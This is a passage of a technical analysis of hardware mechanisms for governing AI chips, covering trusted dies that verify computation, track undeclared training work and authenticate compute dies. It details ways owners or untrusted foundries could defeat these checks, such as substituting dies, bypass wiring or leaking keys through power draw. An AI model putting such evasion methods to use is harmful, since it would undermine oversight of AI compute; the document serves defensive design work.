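For existing hardware, Petrie and Aarne favour replacing the network interface card, which connects a server to the rest of the data centre, because other companies can make these cards and they already handle data at high speed. A chiplet inside the package could guard the faster connections, but a die made on an old process would struggle to keep up with 3,000 gigabytes a second.

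The interlock also has to interpret the data. It can record that two matrices went in and a third came out, but it can't directly verify that the third is the product of the first two. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the guarantee processor could recompute a random portion of each result. Ideally, it would be powerful enough to repeat the work of one of the 192 main processing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip. Blackwell is a 4 nm-class chip, so by the square rule, the same unit would need about 500 times the area on a 90 nm trusted die. The trusted die would then have to be more than twice as large as the whole accelerator.

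### Checking a matrix multiplication

A small die can avoid most of this cost, because checking a matrix multiplication is much easier than doing it. Suppose the compute die multiplies two matrices, *A* and *B*, each with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and returns a result, *C*. Each of the 16.8 million entries in *C* takes 4,096 multiplications, so the standard method needs 4,096<sup>3</sup>, or about 69 billion. In the 1970s, the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check the result with about 50 million:

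1. After receiving *C*, the trusted die generates a random column, *r*, of 4,096 zeros and ones.
2. It multiplies *B* by *r*, then multiplies *A* by the answer. This gives *A*(*Br*).
3. It multiplies *C* by *r*.
4. If *A*(*Br*) and *Cr* are different, *C* is wrong.

The trusted die multiplies a matrix by a single column three times instead of multiplying two matrices together. Each of the three takes 4,096<sup>2</sup>, or 16.8 million, multiplications, so the total is less than a thousandth of the original work.

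A correct *C* always passes, while a wrong *C* passes at most half the time. If *C* has a wrong entry in some row, that entry affects the comparison only when the matching entry of *r* is 1. Switching that entry of *r* between 0 and 1 therefore changes the difference between the two answers for that row, whatever the rest of *r* contains. The difference can be zero for at most one of the two values, and the trusted die picks between them at random.

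Each further round, with a new random column, at least halves the chance of missing an error. Twenty rounds take a billion multiplications, about 1.5 per cent of the original work, and miss a wrong result less than one time in a million. The trusted die can get an even smaller chance of error from a single round by filling *r* with random numbers from a large range. But it has to keep *r* secret until it has *C*, because a compute die that knew *r* in advance could produce a wrong *C* that passes.

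Freivalds' check is also much better at finding small changes than recomputing random entries. With 50 million multiplications, the trusted die could recompute 12,288 entries of *C*. If only one entry were wrong, this would have a 0.07 per cent chance of catching it, compared with at least 50 per cent for one round of Freivalds' check. If the compute die had fabricated a large part of *C*, either method would catch it.

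Moving the data is harder than doing the arithmetic. At the peak speed Petrie and Aarne give for an H100, the chip could do this multiplication with 8-bit numbers in about 70 microseconds. To check every result at that pace, the trusted die would have to take in over 700 gigabytes a second, because the three matrices total 50 megabytes at one byte per entry.

Checking a random 1 per cent of the multiplications would reduce the average data rate to about 7 gigabytes a second. If the compute die then falsified 1,000 results, the chance of the trusted die missing all of them would be about 1 in 23,000, provided each check was thorough and nothing revealed in advance which results it would check.

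### Verifiable ASICs

Freivalds' check covers one matrix multiplication at a time. The Verifiable ASICs project aimed to use a chip from a trusted older foundry to check whole computations by an untrusted ASIC, a chip designed for one particular job. Wahby and colleagues built their first system, Zebra, on interactive proofs, in which the untrusted chip (the prover) convinces the trusted chip (the verifier) that its results are correct by answering random questions.

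Zebra represents a computation as an arithmetic circuit, which is a series of layers of additions and multiplications. The numbers are whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime. The check then works backwards through the layers:

1. The verifier sends the input, and the prover returns what it claims is the output.
2. The verifier picks a random point and uses it to combine all the output values into a single number.
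3. Through a series of further random questions, the prover has to justify that number in terms of a similar number for the layer before.
4. They repeat this for every layer until they reach the input. The verifier already has the input, so it can check the last number for itself.

The method works because each layer's values define a polynomial, and two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a tiny fraction of points. If the output is wrong, the prover almost certainly has to give a false number for each earlier layer in turn, until the last false number doesn't match the real input.

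For a circuit with *d* layers of *G* operations, |*y*| output values and a prime *p*, the chance that a wrong output gets through is less than

(⌈log<sub>2</sub>|*y*|⌉ + 5*d* log<sub>2</sub>*G*) / *p*

With 20 layers, 16,384 operations and outputs per layer, and a prime of 2<sup>61</sup> − 1, this is less than one in a quadrillion. This bound holds regardless of the prover's computing power.

The verifier's work grows with the number of layers and the size of the input and output, but only very slowly with the width of the layers. Keeping the verifier's work small adds to the prover's. Wahby and colleagues put the prover's overhead in existing proof systems at 100,000 times the work of the computation itself or more. They reasoned that this might still be worthwhile if the untrusted chip was so much more advanced that the two chips together used fewer resources than doing everything on the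 trusted one.

In simulations that paired a 350 nm verifier with a 7 nm prover, Zebra broke even with the trusted chip alone only when the two processes were more than a decade apart and the computation involved tens of thousands of operations that fit naturally into an arithmetic circuit. It was two to three times better than the trusted chip alone on large number-theoretic transforms, which are used in signal processing and cryptography, and about twice as good on several hundred parallel elliptic-curve operations. Even in these cases, it was orders of magnitude less efficient than running the computation on the untrusted chip without a proof.

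Zebra also needed a trusted party to do some calculations in advance and deliver them to the operator on a hard drive. The team's *Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing* (Wahby, Ji and colleagues, 2017) called this assumption "preposterous" and presented a second system, Giraffe, that counts the advance work as part of its overhead. Giraffe spreads that work over many identical copies of a calculation with different inputs. It breaks even on energy at about 30 copies and can handle computations 500 times larger than Zebra's, but it does less well once the cost of making the chips is included. The team simulated detailed hardware designs for both systems but manufactured neither.

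AI workloads partly fit these conditions. Their huge numbers of identical multiplications and additions suit Giraffe. But between matrix multiplications, neural networks use steps such as replacing every negative number with zero. This requires comparisons, which take up a lot of space in an arithmetic circuit. AI chips also use rounded numbers of fixed length, and translating those into Zebra's arithmetic makes the circuit even larger.

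The process gap between the trusted die and the compute die could also be too small. By the cube rule for energy, going from 350 nm to 7 nm cuts the energy per operation by a factor of 125,000. With a trusted die at 90 nm and a compute die at 28 nm, the factor is only about 33, which leaves very little energy for proofs.

For governance, a better test than the break-even point is how much work the proofs add to running the model on the compute die, because nobody would run a frontier AI model on a 90 nm chip. Giraffe's prover does roughly ten times the work of the original computation when the number of copies is large. Petrie and Aarne guess that AI developers would accept an extra cost of 1 or 2 per cent in ordinary circumstances, 5 per cent to satisfy regulations, and 20 per cent with strong political support. Researchers have built faster proof systems since 2017, but meeting those limits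 would require an enormous reduction in overhead. Freivalds' check looks more practical for a trusted die because the compute die does no extra arithmetic and only has to send its data.

### Noise in analog results

Both approaches work best when there is exactly one right answer. Digital AI chips already complicate this because they round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. On an analog compute die, every entry of *C* contains some random error, so *A*(*Br*) and *Cr* will differ even when nobody has cheated. The trusted die therefore has to allow a margin of error, and a cheat could make small changes that stay within it.

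For a rough estimate, suppose the errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a typical size (standard deviation) of σ. Suppose also that *r* contains +1s and −1s, which work as well as zeros and ones. Each entry of *Cr* then combines 4,096 errors. Because they partly cancel, the total error has a typical size of √4,096 × σ, or 64σ.

The trusted die compares 4,096 such entries in every round. Keeping false alarms to about one round in 400 requires a margin of five times the typical size, or 320σ. A single entry of *C* could then be wrong by 250 times its normal error and still usually pass. More rounds would help somewhat, but would not remove the noise already in *C*.

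This matters more for catching information hidden in the results than for catching a compute die that skips the work. A made-up matrix would be wrong nearly everywhere and would fail the check. But the last binary digit of a noisy entry is close to random, so a malicious die could replace it with one bit of encrypted data, and the change would be very hard to detect. A single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix could hide about 2 megabytes this way.

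Zebra and Giraffe prove that an output is exactly right, so an honest analog die would fail the check almost every time. A designer could instead try to prove that the output is close enough to the right answer, but this again requires comparisons.

### Correct work and undeclared work

Even a perfect check covers only the work the owner submits. Suppose an accelerator spends 60 per cent of its time answering customers' questions and the other 40 per cent training a model the owner has not declared. The owner can still provide a valid proof for every answer, because each proof shows only that a particular output follows from a particular input, so the proofs would not reveal the training.

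Governance therefore needs evidence of completeness, meaning that the declared work is all the work, as well as correctness. (Wahby and colleagues use "completeness" in its technical sense, which is that the verifier always accepts an honest prover. That does not help here.)

An inspector could ask the owner to account for all of the chip's capacity. If an accelerator can do 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and the owner proves that it did 10<sup>15</sup> useful ones every second, it had no time for anything else. This works only if the inspector knows the chip's true maximum speed, which the untrusted foundry determines. A die with 20 per cent more circuits than its specification lists could complete all the declared work on time and have a sixth of its capacity left over.

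Power measurements offer a partial check on this. Petrie and Aarne consider power use difficult to falsify without physically modifying the hardware, and an existing flexHEG prototype measures it in detail. A trusted die on the power supply path could distinguish a busy accelerator from an idle one without relying on the compute die. Undeclared work would be harder to detect if the compute die were secretly more efficient than its specification suggests, because the declared work would use less power than expected and the undeclared work could use the rest.

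The trusted die could also copy the accelerator's memory at random moments and store a hash of each copy, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. Petrie and Aarne describe an audit in which the developer later has to produce the full copies, along with the code and data that explain how the memory got from one state to the next. The developer would find it hard to explain an undeclared model in memory. However, the auditors would need access to sensitive information, and the copies would not include anything held inside the compute die.

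Petrie and Aarne's most detailed proposal counts the floating-point operations (FLOPs) behind each piece of data. Every interlock keeps a table with one entry for each accelerator that could have contributed to the data it holds. When an accelerator sends data to another, its interlock sends the table too, and the receiving interlock keeps the higher of the two figures for each accelerator. If one accelerator does 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second, which does 1,000 more and sends it back, the table's entries add up to the correct total of 3,000. A single running total would count the first 2,000 twice and give 5,000. For a million accelerators, the table needs only about 30 megabytes.

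An owner could try to cheat by saving a partly trained model, taking it out of the system and bringing it back as if it were new data. To prevent this, the interlock could accept large amounts of outside data only if an auditor had approved it or it had existed for some minimum time. In Petrie and Aarne's example, the system stops any run at 10<sup>26</sup> operations and imposes a three-month delay on outside data. Reaching 10<sup>27</sup> by restarting from saved models would then take at least 30 months.

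The scheme has two gaps when the compute die is untrusted. First, the interlock needs a count of local operations, which Petrie and Aarne suggest taking from the accelerator's performance counters, the instructions sent to it, or its power use. But the untrusted foundry makes the counters and could also make a die that does more than its instructions specify. Second, the tables track data, so they can miss work that never leads to an output. Petrie and Aarne give the example of failed attempts to generate training material.

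An interlock can limit undeclared work more effectively by blocking communication than by counting operations. Training a large model requires thousands of accelerators to exchange data constantly. Petrie and Aarne note that Meta used 16,000 H100s to train its largest Llama 3 model, and cite figures covering 54 days of the run. A single H100 would take more than 2,300 years to do those 54 days of work. If every accelerator's interlock blocks data exchange with accelerators outside an approved group, an undeclared run of that size becomes impossible on isolated chips, whatever the compute dies do internally. Smaller jobs, such as running a finished model or adjusting a small one, can still fit on a single chip. The block also fails if the packaging firm or the owner adds a connection that bypasses the interlock.

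## How the two dies could authenticate each other

The monitors and interlocks described so far act on whatever die is connected to the link. If the packaging firm fitted a different compute die, or the owner swapped one in later, the trusted die would count and block traffic as if it were still connected to the registered die. To prevent this, the trusted die can authenticate the compute die by checking evidence that it is the registered one. The two dies can then encrypt the link so that nobody between them can read or alter what they exchange.

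Computers on the internet do both of these things every day. Both are harder inside an AI chip package because one of the suspected attackers makes the hardware at one end of the link.

### The Xbox and the discrete TPM

An attacker can tap the wires between two chips, though designers have often assumed that nobody would. Microsoft's original Xbox, released in 2001, stored its first startup code in a support chip, along with a secret decryption key. At each startup, the processor fetched this code over a fast, unencrypted connection. In 2002 Andrew Huang, then a graduate student at MIT, built a small circuit board to tap the connection and recovered the key. Other consoles had the same key, so tapping one console let people write startup software that the others would accept too.

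Many laptops protect their disk-encryption key with a discrete Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which sits on its own chip. In the usual Windows setup, the TPM releases the key at startup without asking for a PIN, and on many machines the key then crosses the circuit board unencrypted. In 2024 the security researcher Thomas Roth captured a key from a Lenovo laptop in under a minute with a probe that cost about ten dollars. The TPM specification includes encrypted sessions, but Windows did not use them to send the key.

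Bernhard Kauer reported in 2007 that grounding one pin would reset a discrete module while the computer kept running. An attacker could then send the module the measurements of an approved startup sequence, and it would sign them regardless of what software was actually running. A trusted die has the same weakness if someone can reset it separately from the compute die. A session key that the trusted die loses on reset would at least force the two dies to authenticate again.

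The wires inside a package are shorter and harder to reach than those on a circuit board. *Advancing European Semiconductor and Chiplet Innovation Through the Bavarian Chip Design Center* (Amrouch, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) still treats interposer wiring as a practical target for tampering and for contactless probing, which reads signals without touching the wires.

### A challenge, a reply and a session key

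Suppose that each die holds a private key, and that an authority has signed a certificate for the matching public key. The dies can then authenticate each other and agree on a session key in one exchange:

1. The trusted die generates a nonce and a random secret number, *a*. It sends the nonce and the value *g*<sup>*a*</sup> mod *p*, where *g* and the large prime *p* are public.
2. The compute die generates its own nonce and secret number, *b*, and calculates *g*<sup>*b*</sup> mod *p*. It signs these values together with the ones it received, then sends them back with the signature and its certificate.
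3. The trusted die checks the certificate with the authority's public key, and checks the signature with the public key in the certificate. A recording of an earlier reply fails because it covers a different nonce.
4. The trusted die signs the whole exchange and sends its signature and certificate. The compute die checks them in the same way.
5. Each die raises the value it received to the power of its own secret number. Both get *g*<sup>*ab*</sup> mod *p*. They hash this with the nonces to produce a session key for each direction, then erase *a* and *b*.

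This is a Diffie–Hellman key exchange with signatures added. Someone recording the link sees *g*<sup>*a*</sup> and *g*<sup>*b*</sup> but can't practically compute *g*<sup>*ab*</sup> from them with an ordinary computer. Because the dies erase *a* and *b*, an owner who later extracts a private key still can't decrypt old recordings. The signatures have to cover the exchanged values as well as the nonces. Otherwise an attacker on the interposer could substitute other values, agree on a separate session key with each die, and pass the signed nonces across unchanged.

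After this handshake, the dies can switch to a fast cipher such as AES-GCM, which encrypts each packet and adds a short tag that only a holder of the session key can compute. Each packet also needs a number that never repeats under the same key. Petrie and Aarne warn that even one repeat could let an attacker infer the secret key. Running a new handshake at every power-up is a simple way to avoid repeats, since neither die has to store where the numbering stopped. The receiving die rejects packets with a wrong tag or an old number. It can't recover a packet that someone has blocked, so the trusted die should treat a long period without packets as a failed check.

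In the protocol that Petrie and Aarne propose for flexHEG devices, each guarantee processor generates one session key for everything it sends, because AI chips often send the same data to many others. It delivers that key to every approved recipient, encrypted with the recipient's public key. An attacker who compromises one recipient can then read the sender's traffic to all the others, or forge it. Two dies in a package can avoid that risk by agreeing on keys that only they share. A two-die design could still use Petrie and Aarne's method of distributing public keys, in which each party that monitors manufacturing publishes its own table of device keys and anyone can compare the tables. If one government added a key for an unregistered compute die, its table would no longer match the rest.

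Step 4 provides less protection than it seems to because the untrusted foundry makes the circuit that checks the trusted die's certificate. The foundry could build that circuit to accept any certificate, including one from a counterfeit trusted die.

### What SPDM and UCIe provide

The two dies could authenticate each other using an existing protocol, the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), from the industry association DMTF. SPDM defines messages for authentication, certificate retrieval, firmware measurement and session key exchange (DMTF, 2023). These messages can travel over any kind of connection, so the dies could exchange them over the die-to-die link. DMTF released version 1.3 in 2023 and version 1.4.0 in May 2025 (*Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification*, 2025). SPDM became an international standard in February 2026 (ISO/IEC, *Security protocol and data model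 (SPDM) collection*, 2026).

DMTF's *SPDM 1.4 Features Overview* (2025) lists support for ML-DSA, ML-KEM and SLH-DSA, which are designed to resist quantum computers. These algorithms would take up more of a small die than elliptic-curve ones. The shortest ML-DSA signature is 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 bytes for a common elliptic-curve signature. Storing the ML-DSA signature in ordinary on-chip memory, at six transistors per bit, takes about 116,000 transistors, almost three times Petrie's estimate for a complete licence-checking block.

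In December 2025 the association also released an authorization specification, which DMTF (2025) describes as a way for a device to check whether a requester may use its protected functions. This resembles checking a licence, but a governance scheme would still have to define what each licence permits and how the chip counts it.

Other standards define the physical link that carries SPDM messages, and the main one for chiplets is Universal Chiplet Interconnect Express (UCIe). Its first version relied on the security features of PCIe and CXL, which connect components on circuit boards. Vashistha and colleagues described it as "silent" on how a designer should secure the package as a whole. The UCIe Consortium added fast signals for throttling and emergency shutdown in version 3.0, released in August 2025.

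UCIe 4.0, released in November 2026, deals with security more directly. According to the consortium's announcement, reprinted in TechPowerUp's *UCIe Consortium Advances from Chiplet Connectivity to System-Level Integration with UCIe 4.0*, a new feature called Trusted Reporting of Chiplet State is meant to help a system verify that each chiplet is operating as expected, and new management channels protect messages in both directions against unauthorised changes.

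A trusted die could use these channels to send licence decisions and shutdown commands. But the untrusted foundry would make the circuits that measure the compute die's state and respond to shutdown commands, so a report on that state could arrive unaltered and still be false. The channels carry only management messages, so to protect the model's data, a designer would need to encrypt it separately.

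### An encrypted link for small chiplets

UCIe may be too fast for a trusted die made on an old process. According to Amrouch and colleagues, it needs at least eight lanes, each running at 4 billion transfers a second, which they consider excessive for small, low-power systems. They are developing a simpler link at the Bavarian Chip Design Center and presented it at DATE 2026, a European conference on chip design. It connects two identical chiplets, called SecureSoCs, each with a processor and two kinds of AI accelerator. The link has eight lanes in each direction and needs 18 pins in total. It will encrypt and authenticate every packet.

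This link is still only planned, so nobody can yet measure the finished version's speed or power use. The team plans to build prototypes on programmable chips at the end of 2026, send the 22 nm design to a foundry in the second quarter of 2027, and start joining the chiplets in early 2028.

Amrouch and colleagues want the link to work in three situations: when two chiplets communicate over wiring that an attacker can tap, when a chiplet stores data in memory attached to an untrusted chiplet, and when one chiplet sends messages to another through an untrusted chiplet.

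A trusted die with no network connection of its own could send encrypted attestations to a regulator through the compute die, which would not have the key to decrypt them. The compute die could drop the attestations, but then the regulator would not send a new licence.

Storing data in the compute die's memory is riskier. Encryption and tags would reveal any change to the data, but the compute die could return an old copy whose tag is still valid. If the data included the remaining licence allowance, the owner could spend the same allowance repeatedly. The trusted die therefore needs to keep the allowance in its own memory, or at least keep a counter there that identifies the latest copy.

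### Where the compute die's secret comes from

All these protocols assume that the compute die holds a secret that no other die has. A key fixed in the masks, the stencils that a foundry uses to print circuits, wouldn't work because every die printed from the same masks would have the same key. The foundry could also read the key in the design files.

It is better to write a different key into each die after manufacture, as SHIELD's contractors did. If someone other than the foundry writes and certifies the keys, surplus dies will not have valid ones. A physical unclonable function (PUF) instead derives the key from manufacturing variation, so the die does not have to store it when the power is off. The designer can put the PUF on the compute die or in the interposer.

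| Source of identity | What the foundry could do | What the packaging firm could do | What the owner could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key in the masks | Copy the key from the layout | Use any genuine die in place of another | Extract the key once and impersonate every die |
| Key written into each die | Add a circuit that leaks the key | Copy keys, if it writes them | Extract the key from one die and give it to another |
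| PUF on the compute die | Replace the PUF with a value it can copy | Register the wrong die | Measure the PUF and imitate it |
| PUF in a trusted interposer | Supply a different compute die, which the PUF does not measure | Register the wrong combination of dies | Replace the compute die, unless it also has its own secret |

Someone also has to record which key or PUF response belongs to which die. This step, called enrolment, usually happens around the time of packaging. If the packaging firm does this alone, it can register a substitute die as genuine, and every later check will accept that die.

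The foundry has subtler options than copying a key. For example, it could make the compute die's random number generator predictable. The die would complete every handshake correctly, but anyone who knew the pattern could work out *b*, calculate the session key and read the traffic on the link.

### InterPUF

Many PUFs race two signals along paths that are supposed to be identical. Small manufacturing differences determine which signal arrives first, and a circuit called an arbiter records the result as one bit. *InterPUF* (Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, 2026) proposes running these races through the wiring of a reconfigurable interposer, whose switches can change the routes between chiplets.

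In their example, the interposer has a 16 × 16 grid of routing tiles, with 40 to 80 suitable pairs of routes. Each pair has eight variants, which gives 320 to 640 bits in total. They expect 60 to 80 per cent of these bits to be stable enough to keep, and hash those into a 256-bit digest that identifies the interposer. They call a 256-bit digest readily achievable, but at the low end of both ranges only 192 bits would be stable, which would make the digest easier to guess than its length suggests.

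All the delay circuits are in the interposer, and the chiplets are only the start and end points of the routes. Changing the compute die should therefore leave the digest much the same. To identify the compute die, InterPUF relies on an identifier and a secret that the die already has. During enrolment, the die combines them with the interposer's digest:

*G* = SHA-256(identifier ‖ secret ‖ interposer digest ‖ enrolment tag)

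The symbol ‖ means joining the values end to end. The interposer stores *G*. In later checks, the interposer and the die use a garbled circuit, a cryptographic method for computing a joint result without either side revealing its inputs. The die supplies its identifier and secret, and the interposer supplies *G* and the digest. The interposer learns only whether the inputs match and receives a token for the session.

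A genuine die fails this check if it is moved to another interposer, because the digest is different. For governance, that could tie a compute die to one trusted interposer, which SHIELD's dielet could not do. But the tie holds only if the compute die's secret does not leak, and the untrusted foundry makes the circuit that stores it. Tashdid and colleagues also assume that enrolment is trusted, and they exclude chiplets deliberately designed to be malicious.

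#### The 0.23 per cent figure

InterPUF's headline area overhead of 0.23 per cent covers only the PUF and its routing, measured against the smallest of five open-source chip designs. Against the largest, the overhead is 0.05 per cent. Each chiplet also needs a cryptographic block that adds between 0.48 and 2.02 per cent. Tashdid and colleagues estimated these figures for a 14 nm process using synthesis, in which software converts a design into circuits and estimates their size. They have not built the design, even on a programmable chip.

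InterPUF's published area is 0.0078 square millimetres per chiplet. This equals the PUF routing plus the cryptographic block, so it appears to omit the hardware that runs the garbled circuit. *AuthenTree*, by the same three researchers, lists 0.0996 square millimetres for their earlier SAFE-SiP scheme, which did include such hardware. A complete InterPUF could therefore be several times larger than published, though still tiny compared with an AI chip.

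The speed also depends on which steps one counts. Reading the PUF takes about 2 nanoseconds and hashing takes less than 32, which explains the "tens of nanoseconds" in the paper's abstract. The interposer must also send up to a megabyte of data for the garbled circuit, which adds 5 to 30 microseconds but is still very fast for a check at startup.

#### Reliability and prediction

The evidence for the PUF comes from a software model of five chips. Repeated readings of the same bit agreed 98.2 per cent of the time, but a single wrong input bit completely changes a hash. If each of 256 bits had an independent 1.84 per cent chance of flipping, all of them would be right in fewer than one reading in a hundred. An interposer that regenerated its digest at every startup would need to select its bits more strictly or add error correction, which Tashdid and colleagues treat as optional.

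They also tested whether an attacker could learn to predict the PUF by training a simple statistical model on 8,000 simulated challenges and responses. The model predicted new responses correctly 46.7 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. This is a fairly weak attack, because an owner who found a way to read the raw responses could collect many more of them and use better methods.

#### Checking the wiring

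InterPUF also checks the interposer's wiring, which may be its most useful feature for governance. The interposer starts with two matched routes, with all their switches in the slower position. It then speeds up the losing route one stage at a time until that route wins consistently. The number of stages sped up should be similar across an undamaged interposer, so an unusual number suggests that someone has added a delay, perhaps by tapping or diverting a route.

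Repeating this check could detect whether a packaging firm or owner had altered an existing route, but it would miss a new wire that does not affect any measured route.

### AuthenTree

AuthenTree spreads verification over several chiplets so that an attacker who compromises one of them can't approve a counterfeit. The system's integrator supplies a set of chiplets that first check one another. A group from this set then checks each of the other chiplets, using a hash of its signature and a fresh nonce. Each member of the group holds only part of the secret, so none can approve a chiplet alone.

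If a chiplet fails, a different group tests it again over different wiring where possible. A chiplet that fails on every route is probably counterfeit or broken, while one that fails on a single route probably has a wiring problem.

AuthenTree cannot split the verification in a package with only one trusted die. It would make more sense in a package with several small trusted dies, perhaps one from each of three rival governments, where at least two governments would have to cooperate to approve a counterfeit. AuthenTree also assumes that the compute die has a signature that is hard to copy, and it does not detect Trojans.

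The reported overhead is about 7,000 square micrometres per chiplet, or 0.48 to 2.02 per cent of its area, depending on the chiplet's size. By the square rule, this 14 nm circuit would occupy about 0.3 square millimetres at 90 nm, which is acceptable. Hashing takes 96 clock cycles at 1 GHz, so the delay is under a microsecond. These figures also come from simulation and synthesis.

AuthenTree's security tests are less informative. The researchers changed bits in a signature, or left out one chiplet's contribution, and found that the final hash changed substantially. Any correct implementation of SHA-256 would behave this way, so the tests provide little evidence of how well the protocol would resist an attacker who understood it.

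### Recognising a die with no digital logic

Most analog compute dies would probably include some digital control circuits, which could hold a key. A purely analog die could not calculate a signature or a hash, so the trusted die would have to recognise it by applying test voltages and comparing the output currents with those recorded at enrolment. The trusted die might recognise a photonic die in a similar way, from the exact wavelengths to which its components respond.

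The test has to measure something the owner doesn't normally change. An analog memory array's response depends mainly on the neural network weights the owner has loaded, so the trusted die could first load a standard test pattern, or use a reserved block of cells. The remaining differences in the response would then come from manufacturing.

#### How much drift the test can tolerate

Analog components change with temperature and age, so even the right die will not match its record exactly. A simple model gives an idea of how much change is acceptable. Suppose that the manufacturing errors vary between dies with a standard deviation of *s*, that every measurement adds random noise with a standard deviation of σ, and that a die's errors have drifted by a typical amount *d* since enrolment. If the trusted die averages the squared differences between the record and the new measurements, it should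 get roughly

- 2σ² + *d*² for the right die
- 2σ² + 2*s*² for a different die.

With *s* at 3 per cent of full scale and σ at 1 per cent, a different die scores 20. The right die scores 2 before any drift and 6 after a drift of 2 per cent. Once the drift reaches √2 × *s*, or about 4.2 per cent, the right die also scores 20 and the test can't tell the two dies apart. Taking more measurements makes each average more precise but doesn't separate the two scores.

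If warming changes every response by the same factor, the trusted die can cancel the effect by comparing ratios instead of absolute values. It could also update its record after every successful test, so that it only has to allow for drift since the last one. But a genuine chip that had spent a year in storage might then fail the test, and loosening the threshold for such cases would also make it easier to substitute another die.

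InterPUF's simulations do not help much here because they model changes in temperature and voltage as occasional random bit flips instead of steady drift. Tashdid and colleagues list ageing among the effects they still need to test on real silicon.

#### Imitating an analog die

An owner could also build a digital chip that imitates the analog array. Matrix multiplication is linear, so the response of an array with 4,096 inputs to any test is a weighted sum of its responses to 4,096 basic tests. An owner who could measure those 4,096 responses could predict all the others, including the effects of manufacturing errors, as long as the array behaved linearly. The digital chip could then calculate the expected answer and add realistic noise.

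Imitating one answer from a 4,096 × 4,096 array takes 16.8 million multiplications. If the real die answers in 100 nanoseconds, a strict deadline would require the digital chip to do 1.7 × 10<sup>14</sup> multiplications a second. That is about a sixth of an H100's peak rate for 8-bit numbers, without counting the time to move the data. The deadline would stop an imitation that used a cheap chip, but not necessarily one that used another AI accelerator. A reserved block of 64 × 64 cells would offer much less protection, since imitating it takes only 4,096 multiplications.

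The foundry could also make dies with adjustable errors, then tune one die to match another. An analog fingerprint therefore seems better for detecting an accidental or careless substitution than for stopping a well-funded owner. Measurements of these errors might be more useful as calibration data, which the trusted die could withhold.

### What encryption would cost

Petrie and Aarne estimate the cost of encrypting an H100's connections by comparing the work involved with the chip's peak speed of 1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup> 8-bit operations a second. They allow 50 operations per byte for AES-256 and another 25 for the authentication tag, so the share of the chip's operations is

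data rate in bytes per second × 75 / (1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup>)

The last column below adds a separate calculation for a trusted die. It assumes that one encryption engine on an old process can handle a 16-byte block per clock cycle at 500 MHz, which is 8 gigabytes a second.

| Connection | Data rate | Share of an H100's operations | Engines on the trusted die |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe | 128 GB/s | 0.5% | 16 |
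| NVLink | 900 GB/s | 3.4% | 113 |
| Memory | 3,000 GB/s | 11.4% | 375 |

These results agree with Petrie and Aarne's rounded figures of 0.5, 3 and 11 per cent. Their printed formula for PCIe mistakenly uses the memory's data rate of 3,000 gigabytes a second. That rate would give 11 per cent, so they must have used a rate close to 128 gigabytes a second to get 0.5 per cent.

The figure of 75 operations per byte is a rough estimate. AES-256 has 14 rounds, so at four operations per round the total would be 56 instead of 50. Adding half of that for the authentication tag gives 84, which raises the shares to 3.8 per cent for NVLink and 12.7 per cent for memory. But circuits designed for AES should use much less energy than general arithmetic units. They need not add much delay either, since AES-GCM can prepare most of the encryption before the data arrives.

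Licence messages and status reports are so small that one engine could easily encrypt them. Encrypting all PCIe traffic also looks feasible, but using an old-process die to protect the memory connection would be very demanding. The compute die would also need matching encryption circuits at its end of each connection.

Petrie and Aarne suggest a less demanding method that authenticates only some of the traffic. The devices share a secret random seed that determines which blocks carry real tags and which carry fake ones. If 1 per cent of the tags are real and the receiver checks all the real ones, someone who alters 500 blocks has a 0.7 per cent chance of escaping detection. The tags do not encrypt the data, so someone who intercepts the traffic can still read it.

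This would protect against an owner tampering with the link, provided the owner can't get the seed. It wouldn't protect against the compute die's foundry, because the compute die needs the seed to generate the tags.

### What a successful handshake leaves open

A die from a hostile foundry can have a genuine key and certificate, complete the handshake, encrypt everything properly and still start misbehaving months later. For instance, it might report only half of its operations or corrupt the results of one customer's calculations.

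#### One die answering for another

A genuine die could also answer challenges for a different one. A packaging firm could connect a registered compute die to the trusted die and an unregistered die behind it. The registered die would answer the challenges while the unregistered one did some or all of the computing.

Requiring the session key for all later traffic makes this harder, because the die that answers the challenge must also encrypt and decrypt the data. An honestly made die would not be designed to share its session key or act as a relay, but a hostile foundry could build one that does either.

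The trusted die could time the replies to check how far they had travelled. Electrical signals cover about 15 centimetres per nanosecond at best in typical circuit materials, so a die one metre away would add at least 13 nanoseconds to a round trip, while one a centimetre away could add as little as 0.13 nanoseconds. Calculating a signature takes far longer than either delay, and small variations in that time could hide the extra distance. Distance-bounding protocols avoid this problem by timing very simple replies, often one bit long, but distinguishing two dies in the same package would still be difficult.

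#### A second path

Perfect encryption on one link does not stop the compute die from using another. The foundry could add extra contacts to the die, or keep a test port active that the specification lists as disabled. If the packaging firm or owner then connected a wire to either, the trusted die would receive correctly encrypted traffic from a compute die that appeared nearly idle, while the real work used the other connection.

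An active interposer from a trusted foundry, like the one Williams and colleagues propose, would help if every contact on the compute die landed on it. An attacker would then have to add a connection to the top or side of the compute die, which an inspector might find more easily than a few extra wires underneath.

The compute die would still need electricity, and it could send a slow signal by varying how much it draws. The signal would be far too slow for training a model with other chips, but fast enough to leak a key. At one bit per second, an owner measuring the power supply could receive a 256-bit session key in just over four minutes, and then decrypt everything on the protected link until the dies agreed on a new key.

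## Whether the compute die works without the trusted die

An owner who can't deceive the trusted die may be able to run the compute die without it. SHIELD's host chips keep working after someone removes the dielet, and if a compute die also works without its trusted die, the owner can escape a licence check just as easily. To enforce a licence, the trusted die has to supply something that the compute die needs and can't get anywhere else.

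### The enforcement argument

The argument that a trusted die can enforce limits has four premises:

1. The compute die needs a particular thing to do useful work.
2. In the finished package, only the trusted die supplies it.
3. The owner can't supply a substitute.
4. The foundry can't build a version of the compute die that does without it.

If all four are true, removing the trusted die leaves the owner with a useless chip, and so does letting the licence expire.

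Few things satisfy all four conditions. Every chip needs electricity, but anyone can supply it. Only the holder of the private key can issue a signed licence, but the compute die needs a licence only if the foundry builds it to check for one, and the foundry is untrusted.

How hard it must be to replace the trusted die with a substitute depends on how many chips the owner wants to free. Petrie aims to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. If a bypass took one technician a week per chip, 100 technicians would need about two years to free 10,000 chips, and the work would be hard to keep secret. A bypass that took a year to develop but then freed each chip in a minute would be far worse for the regulator.

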